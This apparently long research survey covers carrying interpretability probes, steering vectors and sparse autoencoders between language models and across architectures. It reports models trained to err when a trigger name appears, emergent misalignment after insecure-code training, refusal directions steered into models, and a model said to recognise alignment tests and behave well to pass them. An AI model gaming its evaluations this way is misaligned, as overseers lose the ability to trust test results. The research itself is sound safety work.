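h₁ ≈ h₂F + constant (the reverse map, from target to source)

h₂ ≈ h₁G + constant (the forward map, from source to target)

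The usual method is ridge regression. For the reverse map, it chooses the F and the constant that minimise

Σ ‖h₁ − h₂F − constant‖² + λ‖F‖²

where the sum runs over the prompts and λ sets a penalty on large entries in F. Stack the activations into matrices H₁ and H₂, with one row per prompt and the averages subtracted, and the solution is

F = (H₂ᵀH₂ + λI)⁻¹H₂ᵀH₁

As λ approaches zero, this becomes H₂⁺H₁, the formula for direct standardization. The penalty helps because a residual stream has thousands of coordinates, often more than there are prompts.

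A probe in the source computes the score h₁w₁. In the target, only h₂ is available, so we substitute the reverse map:

h₁w₁ ≈ (h₂F)w₁ + constant = h₂(Fw₁) + constant

The weights for the target are therefore w₂ = Fw₁. This is the chemists' equation b₂ = Fb₁, with probe weights in place of calibration weights. The constant shifts every score equally, so it affects where to set an alarm threshold but not how the probe ranks texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) writes activations as columns instead of rows. If M is its matrix for the reverse map, then F = Mᵀ, so the paper states the rule as multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map.

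A steering vector is a change in the activations. If the source moves from h₁ to h₁ + δ₁, the corresponding activations in the target move from h₁G + constant to (h₁ + δ₁)G + constant. The constants cancel, leaving

δ₂ = δ₁G

so a steering vector moves by the forward map.

Suppose the target represents the same two quantities as the source but doubles the first, so (x, y) in the source corresponds to (2x, y) in the target. A probe with weights (1, 1) computes x + y in the source but needs weights (0.5, 1) to do so in the target. A steering vector (1, 1) raises both quantities by one in the source, and its counterpart in the target is (2, 1). If a developer moved the probe by the forward map, its weights would be (2, 1) and its score would be 4x + y, which gives the first quantity four times the weight it should have. The rules for moving probes and steering vectors agree if the map is a pure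 rotation.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When they used the forward map, which is the wrong rule for probes, the probes kept at most 17 per cent of the native probe's performance above chance, compared with at least 86 per cent under the correct rule. Steering vectors also worked better under their own rule in all twelve transfers tested.

A developer can also convert the source's activations for the labelled examples and build a new tool from them, which is the counterpart of the chemists' backward standardization. The new tool depends on the method used to build it. In the example above, a regression on the converted data gives (0.5, 1), which matches the probe rule. But researchers often build a probe by subtracting one class's average activations from another's. The forward map converts these averages too, so a probe rebuilt this way is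 (2, 1). It will work about as well on the target as the target's own difference of averages, which may work very well or hardly at all.

### Transfers within one family

Model stitching runs the early layers of one model, maps the resulting activations into another model and finishes the computation there. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* to connect a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. When GPT-2 small started the computation and GPT-2 medium finished it, the prediction loss was 11 per cent higher than GPT-2 medium's own. For the Gemma pair, it was 39 per cent higher. The larger model evidently uses information that a linear map cannot recover from the smaller one.

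Despite this loss, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to converted activations from the larger one was about as accurate as a native probe, averaged over eight classification tasks. Steering was less consistent. Vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language transferred well for some languages and barely at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages.

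Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs, which requires both maps. An SAE's encoder reads activations as a set of probes would, so it needs the reverse map. Its decoder adds directions back together, so it needs the forward map. An SAE transferred to a larger model can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. The transferred SAEs were clearly worse than native ones, but they were a good starting point for further training. For the Pythia pair, starting from the transferred SAE took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch to reach about 90 per cent of variance explained.

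These were easy cases because the two models in each pair came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. A developer who wants to use another company's published tool has to map between models from different families.

### Mixed results across families

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attempts to carry tools between language models with a fitted map. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off. They used models with up to 3 billion parameters and fitted each map on data from the task itself. Agarwal (2026) found that steering vectors for most concepts transferred between models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, but results were worse for smaller models.

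Agarwal's main comparison covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that carried vectors had the intended effect 71.0 per cent of the time and native vectors 68.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison also included a baseline and a universal vector, and all four results lay between 65.7 and 71.0 per cent. That range is too narrow for the comparison to show much about whether carried vectors are as good as native ones.

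Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got the most discouraging result. He trained four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they began inserting unrequested code into their answers. For each model, he computed a direction by subtracting the average activations before this training from the average after it. Removing a model's own direction cut the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

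Syed then used ridge maps to carry the directions between models. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction cut the number of affected answers by 13 to 46, but in all six, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half of that reduction. The carried directions changed the behaviour without being specific to it, so using one as a safety measure would mean disturbing the model without reliably targeting the unwanted behaviour.

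It is not clear why random directions had little effect in the native tests but a large one here. Syed suggests that the target model may be sensitive to any disturbance in that part of its activations. The carried vectors may also have been longer than the native ones, which would have made the matching random vectors longer too. He used the same 115 prompts to find the directions, fit the maps and test the results. That is a small number for fitting a map between spaces with more than a thousand dimensions.

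The same directions did better at reading. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they distinguished activations from before and after the training with 72 to 93 per cent accuracy. For the three transfers into Gemma, however, the uncertainty was too large for the accuracy to mean much, with one 95 per cent interval running from 8 to 97 per cent.

### Three tools and 110 pairs

In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test on 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They mapped activations between all 110 ordered pairs of models, using the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, scaled to length one. They transferred three tools, all built from differences of averages, by converting the source model's labelled examples with the map and rebuilding each tool from the converted examples.

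The refusal direction is the average activation for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to the residual stream should make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers counted refusals on 64 held-out harmless requests. The correctness direction is the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. The researchers used it to choose among candidate answers in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The third tool was a probe for whether a film review is positive, built from 100 labelled reviews.

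They measured success by recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E is the refusal rate or the accuracy, and E₀ is its value without the tool. For the correctness direction, E₀ is the model's accuracy when it simply picks the answer it finds most probable. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scores 58 per cent on ARC in this way and 93 per cent with its native direction. A carried direction that scored 86 per cent would therefore have a recovery of 28/35, or 80 per cent. For sentiment, the researchers reported plain accuracy, because one model's native probe was weak enough to make the ratio unstable.

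They mainly varied the prompts used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They then added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool operates on: harmful and harmless requests for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and film reviews for sentiment. Each result below is an average over five runs.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
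|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| General, plus prompts from the tool's own region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The refusal direction carried by the general map recovered 54 per cent of the native effect. Adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests to the data used to fit the map raised this to 102 per cent. The carried sentiment probe was as accurate as the native probes, which averaged 89.5 per cent. In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama listed the jobs as usual when they used the general map, but when they used the map fitted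 with the extra requests, it refused in the same words as under its native direction.

The 102 per cent recovery comes from comparing the carried and native tools at a single steering strength for each target. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95 per cent, so the higher figure does not show that the carried tool is better. ARC has large negative values because using a useless direction amounts to picking answers roughly at random, which is much worse than taking the model's most probable answer.

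The controls make these results more convincing than Syed's because they show that the carried refusal direction worked because of where it pointed. Every push had the same length as the native one, and random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect, whether the researchers drew them in the target model or carried them over from the source.

Model family and size made little difference to how well the refusal direction transferred once the data used to fit the map included the right prompts. Transferred directions recovered 102 per cent of the native effect both within and across families. A direction from the smallest Llama model recovered 101 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model, and one from the 70-billion-parameter model recovered 96 per cent in the smallest. Source size mattered more for the ARC tool. Directions from the two smallest sources recovered between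 −25 and 89 per cent, depending on the target, while those from larger sources averaged at least 86 per cent.

The reading tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models, which is relevant to updates of a single model. With the extra prompts, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools recovered 93 to 101 per cent, and the ARC tool recovered 61 to 92 per cent.

The researchers used each target's native refusal direction to set the steering strength for the carried one. In Qwen2.5-72B, they also moved the intervention from half depth, where the native direction had no effect, to three quarters, where it worked. The controls used the same settings, so comparing the carried direction with them is fair, but a developer without a native tool would have to find the layer and strength by experiment. The researchers also excluded targets whose native tool had too little effect to recover,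 such as Mistral-7B, which seldom refuses even harmful requests.

### Coverage

Why should 512 extra prompts matter so much when the map already has 5,400? Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a score that measures how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's training prompts vary. Let δ be the tool in the source, and define

S = (H₁ᵀH₁ + λI)⁻¹H₁ᵀH₁

Multiplying a vector by S leaves it almost unchanged along directions in which the source activations vary a lot, and shrinks it to zero along directions in which they don't vary at all. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

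c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

To see why this matters, suppose that the two models are related by a linear rule, h₂ = h₁A + constant, plus random noise. Ridge regression then finds G = SA on average, not A itself. The native tool is δA, but the carried tool is δSA, so the missing part is the part of the tool that S removes. From this, Armstrong and colleagues prove a bound on the angle θ between the two tools:

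sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction. κ equals 1 if A stretches the tool's direction by that much, and is larger if A stretches it less.

Suppose a tool is the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and the map's training prompts vary only along the first axis. If λ is very small, S keeps the 3 and deletes the 4, so c = 3/5 = 0.6. If the two models use identical coordinates, κ is 1 and the bound gives sin θ ≤ √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, or about 53 degrees, which is exactly the actual angle between the native tool (3, 4) and the carried tool (3, 0). The map can fit all its data perfectly and still carry the tool badly, as when the chemist's transfer samples varied in only one channel.

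At c = 0.95, the bound is about 18 degrees if κ is 1 and about 39 degrees if κ is 2. In the example with c = 0.6, the bound would be useless if κ were 1.25 or more, because it would allow any angle.

The developer can calculate c without labels from the target, and c tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. For refusal, runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and 94 per cent of them recovered at least 80 per cent. Runs with c below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent on average. The general map's c for refusal averaged 0.88, between these two groups, and the extra prompts raised it to 0.995.

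These thresholds don't apply to other tools. The general map had a c of only 0.64 for the TruthfulQA direction but still recovered 77 per cent of its effect. Even with the extra prompts, the ARC direction's c was only 0.83, yet recovery was 88 per cent. Requiring a c of at least 0.95 would have rejected some tools that worked well, so developers need to calibrate the threshold separately for each kind of tool.

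The score also cannot show which source model to use. Among refusal transfers through the general map, c had almost no correlation with recovery, because the map's prompts were the same for every pair and the pairs differed mainly in κ. Since c depends almost entirely on the source's activations, it would not reveal whether the target represents the concept differently or not at all.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a second check for choosing a source. They replaced some of the target's activations with ones converted from the source and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised refusal recovery through the general map from 54 to 67 per cent, though adding the right prompts helped far more. The source that turned out best gave 80 per cent.

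For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the general map was enough to bring average recovery to 102 per cent again. Of the 500 runs, 97 per cent recovered at least 80 per cent, and the worst recovered 44 per cent. The correctness tools improved more slowly as the researchers added prompts.

Training data can also cover the right topic but miss the activations a tool uses. The general map recovered only 16 per cent of the ARC effect, even though its training data included 600 ARC questions. A developer who checked the list of datasets would have thought that ARC was covered, but the data contained only questions, and the correctness direction operates on a question followed by a candidate answer.

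This account also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that maps fitted in one domain fail in another. In the later study, a map fitted on one domain explained 48 per cent of the variance in activations on new prompts from that domain, but in other domains it usually predicted worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains did nearly as well in each domain as a map fitted on that domain alone, but when the researchers left a domain out, the map failed there. The models were similar enough for a linear map to work, but the map could not extrapolate to domains it had not been fitted on.

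### Reading and steering compared

Sadeghi and Becker asked whether probes or steering vectors transfer better between models when each is mapped by its proper rule. They studied two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, across the six ordered pairs of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted their maps on 12,800 passages of neutral text, mostly unrelated to either concept.

They measured how much of the native probe's AUROC above chance (0.5) the carried probe kept. If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe 0.89, the carried probe keeps 0.39/0.46, or about 85 per cent. For steering, they compared vectors at strengths that changed the target model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, so that no vector did better just because it was applied more strongly.

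The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probes' performance in all 12 combinations of pair and concept. The carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent, less than the probes did in 11 of the 12.

The evidence is weaker by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. They counted a tool as strongly shared if it kept at least 80 per cent and weakly shared if it kept less than 50. Only one of the twelve combinations had a strongly shared probe and a weakly shared steering vector. Both tools were strongly shared in two others. The remaining nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector kept between 50 and 80 per cent.

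The comparison may also favour probes. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a carried probe can separate the classes much less clearly than a native one while losing little AUROC. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the native probes' score and beat steering in 9 of 12 combinations instead of 11. The combinations are also not independent, because they all involve the same three models.

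The most important problem may be that the maps were fitted on neutral text. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on texts about truthfulness or sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues' general map had a similar weakness, and refusal steering improved from 54 to 102 per cent when they added suitable prompts. Adding relevant texts could also remove some of the steering loss that Sadeghi and Becker found. Repeating their comparison with maps fitted on unlabelled concept texts as well would show how much.

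A third concept provides better evidence that reading and steering transfer differently. Sadeghi and Becker built probes and steering vectors for "unknown", meaning that the model failed to answer a question correctly in six attempts. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of native performance. On questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable, carried steering vectors were only 30 to 79 per cent as successful as native ones at making it say that it didn't know the answer. The probes transferred better in all six pairs on either scale.

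This case is also closer to deception than the others because the right label depends on the model. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer. A probe carried over from another model can evidently detect a property of the target model's own processing, at least when the developer can check that property by asking the model repeatedly.

A transferred tool can work even when it differs from the target model's native one. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen pointed no closer to Gemma's native vector than vectors built from shuffled labels did, and one pointed slightly away from it. Yet both kept at least 70 per cent of the native vector's steering effect. Armstrong and colleagues interpret successful refusal transfer as evidence that models share a mechanism. The Gemma case suggests caution about that inference, because vectors that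 point in different directions can produce the same change in behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker also found that, within each model, the direction that best detected truthfulness steered poorly, with only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of a plain difference of averages. A developer who wants to both monitor and change the behaviour should transfer a separate tool for each.

### Carrying a tool or building a new one

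Carrying a tool to a target model also requires prompts run on that model, which the developer could use to build a native tool instead. Armstrong and colleagues compared the options for different numbers of prompts. The sentiment figures below are differences in accuracy from the full native probe.

| Tool and number of prompts | Carried | Native, with labels | Native, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
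| Refusal, 16 of each kind | 103% | 97% | 92% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | 70% | −76% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | 109% | −14% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 96% | 81% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 101% | 86% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −12.7 points | −22.3 points |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | +1.6 points | −22.3 points |

For refusal, a native tool is just as easy to build as a transferred one. The developer has to collect harmful and harmless requests to fit the map, and only needs to know which are which to find a native direction. Sixteen of each gave a native tool with 97 per cent of the full effect, without running a second model or fitting a map.

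Carrying a tool over is more useful when labels are hard to get. Without labels, the researchers had to assume that the main direction of variation among the prompts matched the concept, and this failed badly for ARC and sentiment. The carried ARC direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model, so a developer who can label more than that should probably build a native tool. For sentiment, carrying worked better than building a native tool with 10 labelled reviews and equally well with 50.

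Chemists face the same trade-off with laboratory values. For language models, however, a difference of averages needs few examples, and many safety-relevant labels require only the time to write them down.

### What fitted maps cannot yet do

These results are mostly about single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits. Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs only within one model family, and those SAEs needed more training. A circuit also specifies which components affect one another, which a map between two residual streams does not capture.

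The evidence comes from open-weight models, generally smaller than frontier models. *VERS* (2026) takes a direction that shortens reasoning in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and uses fitted maps to carry it to three larger models, the largest with 235 billion. After the researchers tuned the steering strength, the carried direction reduced the number of tokens by 30 to 35 per cent, while random directions carried through the same maps made the outputs longer. The larger models answered nearly all of the test questions correctly without steering, so the test could not show whether the shorter reasoning would suffice for harder questions.

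This method also requires access to the activations of both models. A company can use it on its own frontier model, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot. The auditor would need the company either to run the prompts and share the activations, or to apply the transferred tool on the auditor's behalf.

The hardest requirement for safety work is knowing where the tool operates. Anyone can write a harmful request to test refusal, but for deception the developer would need prompts on which the new model's activations vary along the direction that separates deception from honesty. If the model never deceives on the prompts used to fit the map, that direction may be missing from the data. The developer could still calculate c, but only for deceptive examples from the source model, and a high value would not show that the new model deceives in the same way.

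## Do tools survive a change of architecture or scale?

A developer who cannot move a finished tool into a new model can build a new one by following the original procedure, which requires no map between the models. But the procedure may rely on something the new model lacks, such as attention patterns, or may need too much compute to run on a larger model. It may also run without errors and produce a tool that measures the wrong thing.

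### Three methods on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024; final version published by AAAI in 2025) tried three transformer interpretability methods on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Both keep a residual stream but replace attention. Mamba moves information between tokens with a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a state-space layer whose matrices depend on the input. RWKV alternates blocks that mix information across tokens with blocks that work much like an MLP.

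The best-controlled comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both were trained on the same dataset, and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same conversations, so architecture is the main remaining difference.

The first experiments tested steering on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Each behaviour had multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed it and one that did not. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations at the two answer letters. Adding it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and barely changed sycophancy in either. RWKV, with 7 billion parameters, responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more steadily. These figures use the best layer for each steering strength, so a developer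 who fixed the layer in advance would probably see smaller effects.

Recurrent models can also be steered through the state that carries information from token to token. Adding a vector to RWKV's state just before its answer made it tell a story in French about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects added together. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

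The next method reads a model's provisional prediction at each layer. The logit lens takes the residual stream h at some layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · U

where Norm is the model's last normalisation step and U is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The tuned lens first applies a correction that the researcher fits separately for each layer:

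TunedLens(h) = Norm(Ah + b) · U

In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. But the logit lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV's. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce predictions, so at early layers the lens mostly returns the input token. Comparing only Mamba with a transformer could have wrongly suggested that recurrence was the cause. The lens also relies on each layer normalising its input, as nearly all recent transformers do. Paulo and colleagues think it may not suit the original 2017 transformer, which normalised after adding each layer's output to its input, so the lens could work less well on an old transformer than on a new recurrent network.

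The last experiment is the closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could find the correct answer to hard questions with Bob. The average AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba, depending on the type of probe, and 0.66 to 0.75 in BTLM. (The study's summary gives 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but that probe's scores on the eleven tasks average 0.71, so the lower figure looks like a misprint.)

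These averages combine very different results across tasks. A logistic regression probe in Mamba scored 0.97 on sentiment but was no better than chance on modular arithmetic and squaring. The BTLM probe also failed on those two, so the failures were not specific to Mamba. The researchers then used the probes' outputs across all layers to flag hard Bob questions as unusual compared with easy Alice ones. This anomaly detector had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM. With only one matched pair of models, gaps this small are weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

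### Features and circuits in Mamba

Circuit analysis, which Paulo and colleagues did not test, depends more on architecture because it follows information through particular components. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied a task for which researchers had already mapped the circuit in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper used patching methods adapted to Mamba and identified a layer as a bottleneck for the task. The convolution in that layer shifts each name one position forward.

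*Towards Universality* (2024) found a similar shift in induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. Mamba's induction circuit resembles the one in transformers, except that information about a token enters the state at the next position. The paper calls this the "Off-by-One motif". A researcher who patched Mamba's state only at the token's own position, as is natural in a transformer, could miss the information and conclude that Mamba has no such circuit.

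The evidence on features is less consistent. *Towards Universality* trained SAEs on both architectures and found that most features were quite similar, though it warns that features the SAEs failed to capture might differ more. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. It found an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. Both results could be right, because two features can fire on the same text but affect the model's output differently.

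The 5 per cent figure should also be compared with a baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Much of any mismatch between architectures could therefore come from the SAEs. *Towards Universality* tries to estimate the effect of architecture separately, which makes its result easier to interpret.

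*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) concludes that Mamba groups concepts in a way specific to its architecture. But its two SAEs expanded the activations by different factors, which the paper acknowledges as a confound. It argues that the grouping in Mamba is too structured for dictionary size to explain, though training SAEs with matching expansion factors would address the confound better. The paper also counts a feature as present whenever its activation is above zero. The neuron studies found that weak activations are much harder to interpret than strong ones, so a higher threshold might change the results.

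These comparisons mostly concern the residual stream. *WriteSAE* (2026) instead develops SAEs for the recurrent state.

### Mixture-of-experts, hybrid and diffusion models

The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues showed that one method can work on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is also a hybrid, in which three of every four layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention. But the study examined neurons inside the MLPs, which work the same way whatever mechanism precedes them, so it does not show that methods for analysing attention heads have a counterpart in the recurrent layers.

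Mixture-of-experts models raise a separate problem for circuit analysis. An inactive neuron in a dense model has received an input and not responded to it, but in a mixture-of-experts model the router may never have sent the token to that neuron. Patching an earlier activation can also make the router choose a different set of neurons, so a small intervention can have an abrupt effect. Attribution patching could miss such a jump because it estimates effects from gradients. Barez and colleagues note more generally that gradient-based estimates may not capture nonlinear effects.

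Diffusion language models depart further from the usual design. Many start from masked text and fill it in over several passes, and each position can use text on both sides. The activations at a given position therefore differ between passes. Many methods for building probes and steering vectors use activations from the last token before the answer, which has no obvious equivalent in a diffusion model. A researcher would have to choose a pass as well as a layer and a position, and test whether that choice works.

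### Very large activations

Some problems depend on the model family even among ordinary transformers. Transformers often produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, typically at the first token. These massive activations let attention heads attend to that token when no other token is more useful, but they also concentrate the variance of the residual stream along one direction. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, this direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

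This makes a standard measure of SAE quality misleading. Researchers usually report the share of variance that an SAE explains. Call the share of variance along the dominant direction w. The SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere:

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

Suppose an SAE leaves 1 per cent of the total variance unexplained, all of it outside the dominant direction. In Gemma 2 9B, where the dominant direction accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, that is about 3 per cent of the remaining variance. In GPT-2, where it accounts for 97 per cent, that is about 33 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

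Massive activations also distort judgements about which features matter. Researchers often rank features by removing each one and measuring how much the model's predictions suffer. Suppose that the dominant component is the vector (10, 0). An SAE can represent it with one feature, as 10 × (1, 0), or with two:

6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6) = (10, 0)

Many SAEs limit only the number of active features, so both solutions are acceptable and the random starting point determines which one the SAE learns. Removing one of the two features leaves (5, 3.75). Nothing now cancels the 3.75, so the predictions get worse and the removed feature looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in an SAE trained from another starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

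Delisle and Tan's remedy resembles the chemists' orthogonal projection. They subtract the dominant component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output so that the language model still receives it. The benefit depended on the model:

| | Affected models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 features with a match, before | 4–39.5% | 87% and 92% |
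| Top 50 features with a match, after | 73–99.5% | 93.5% and 94.5% |

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the correction made features easier to interpret. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict where the feature would fire. For the 100 most important features, average scores rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and slightly in Gemma 2 9B. They fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A small rise or fall may not mean much, because the test used only one SAE of each kind per model and the correction changes which features rank in the top 100. Still, a developer who had tried the correction only on GPT-2 and Pythia would have expected it to help in the other models too.

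Leaving out the first token is a simpler remedy, but it also fails to generalise. It reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 per cent. Someone who had seen it work on Llama could easily assume, wrongly, that it had also worked on Qwen.

The artefact also appears in vision models. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, one direction accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance across image patches. Adding register tokens, spare positions where the model can store intermediate results, reduced this to about 4 per cent. The developer therefore cannot predict whether a model's SAE scores are reliable just from knowing that it is a transformer, and has to calculate w, which requires only a sample of activations.

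### Circuit analysis at larger scale

Researchers first explained induction in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, where induction heads and the earlier heads that feed them are enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and the other standard methods still worked at that size, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that most affected the output. Some heads seemed to identify the correct letter by its position in the list, such as third. But this explained only part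 of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

Chinchilla is now small and old, and researchers have since developed methods that need less computation. An automated search called ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on the slope-based approximation. Neither method removes the difficulty that Lieberum and colleagues met. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, partly because models often have several redundant routes to the same output.

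Another approach is to analyse a more readable copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Circuit Tracer in 2025. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates their outputs using sparse features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. It then graphs how these features influence one another on a single prompt. The nodes are easier to read than whole MLPs or attention heads, but the graph often needs heavy pruning before anyone can follow it. Circuit Tracer also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. In models with recurrent layers, researchers would first have to decide what to hold fixed instead.

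### What laboratories do with their own models

Nearly all the results so far come from open-weight models or small research models. Size alone no longer separates open models from frontier models, since Cammarata reports readable neurons in open models with up to trillions of parameters. Outsiders can therefore test whether a method works at that size, but usually not whether it works with a company's unpublished architecture and training, so for frontier models they depend largely on what the companies report.

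Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate Claude. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, describe how the company's researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the features that were active. Some of these features represent distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers then use the features as probes on other transcripts or trace them through attribution graphs. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

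To reduce the number of activations, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B over each turn of conversation before training the SAE. A judge model chose the new features over ordinary ones 77 per cent of the time as a complete description of a turn, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 per cent accuracy compared with 95 per cent. This is evidence about an open model, not about Claude. The model is also a close relative of the one in which Delisle and Tan found the most extreme massive activations, which could have affected both SAEs.

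Steering has had a more direct use on a frontier model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but that the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent, revealing a problem that the behavioural tests had missed. This figure may not be the model's true rate, because the subtraction removed only some of the awareness and, according to Nanda and colleagues, only partly fixed the tests. Syed's results also suggest comparing the figure with the effect of random vectors.

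Nanda and his colleagues' team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress by experiment. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

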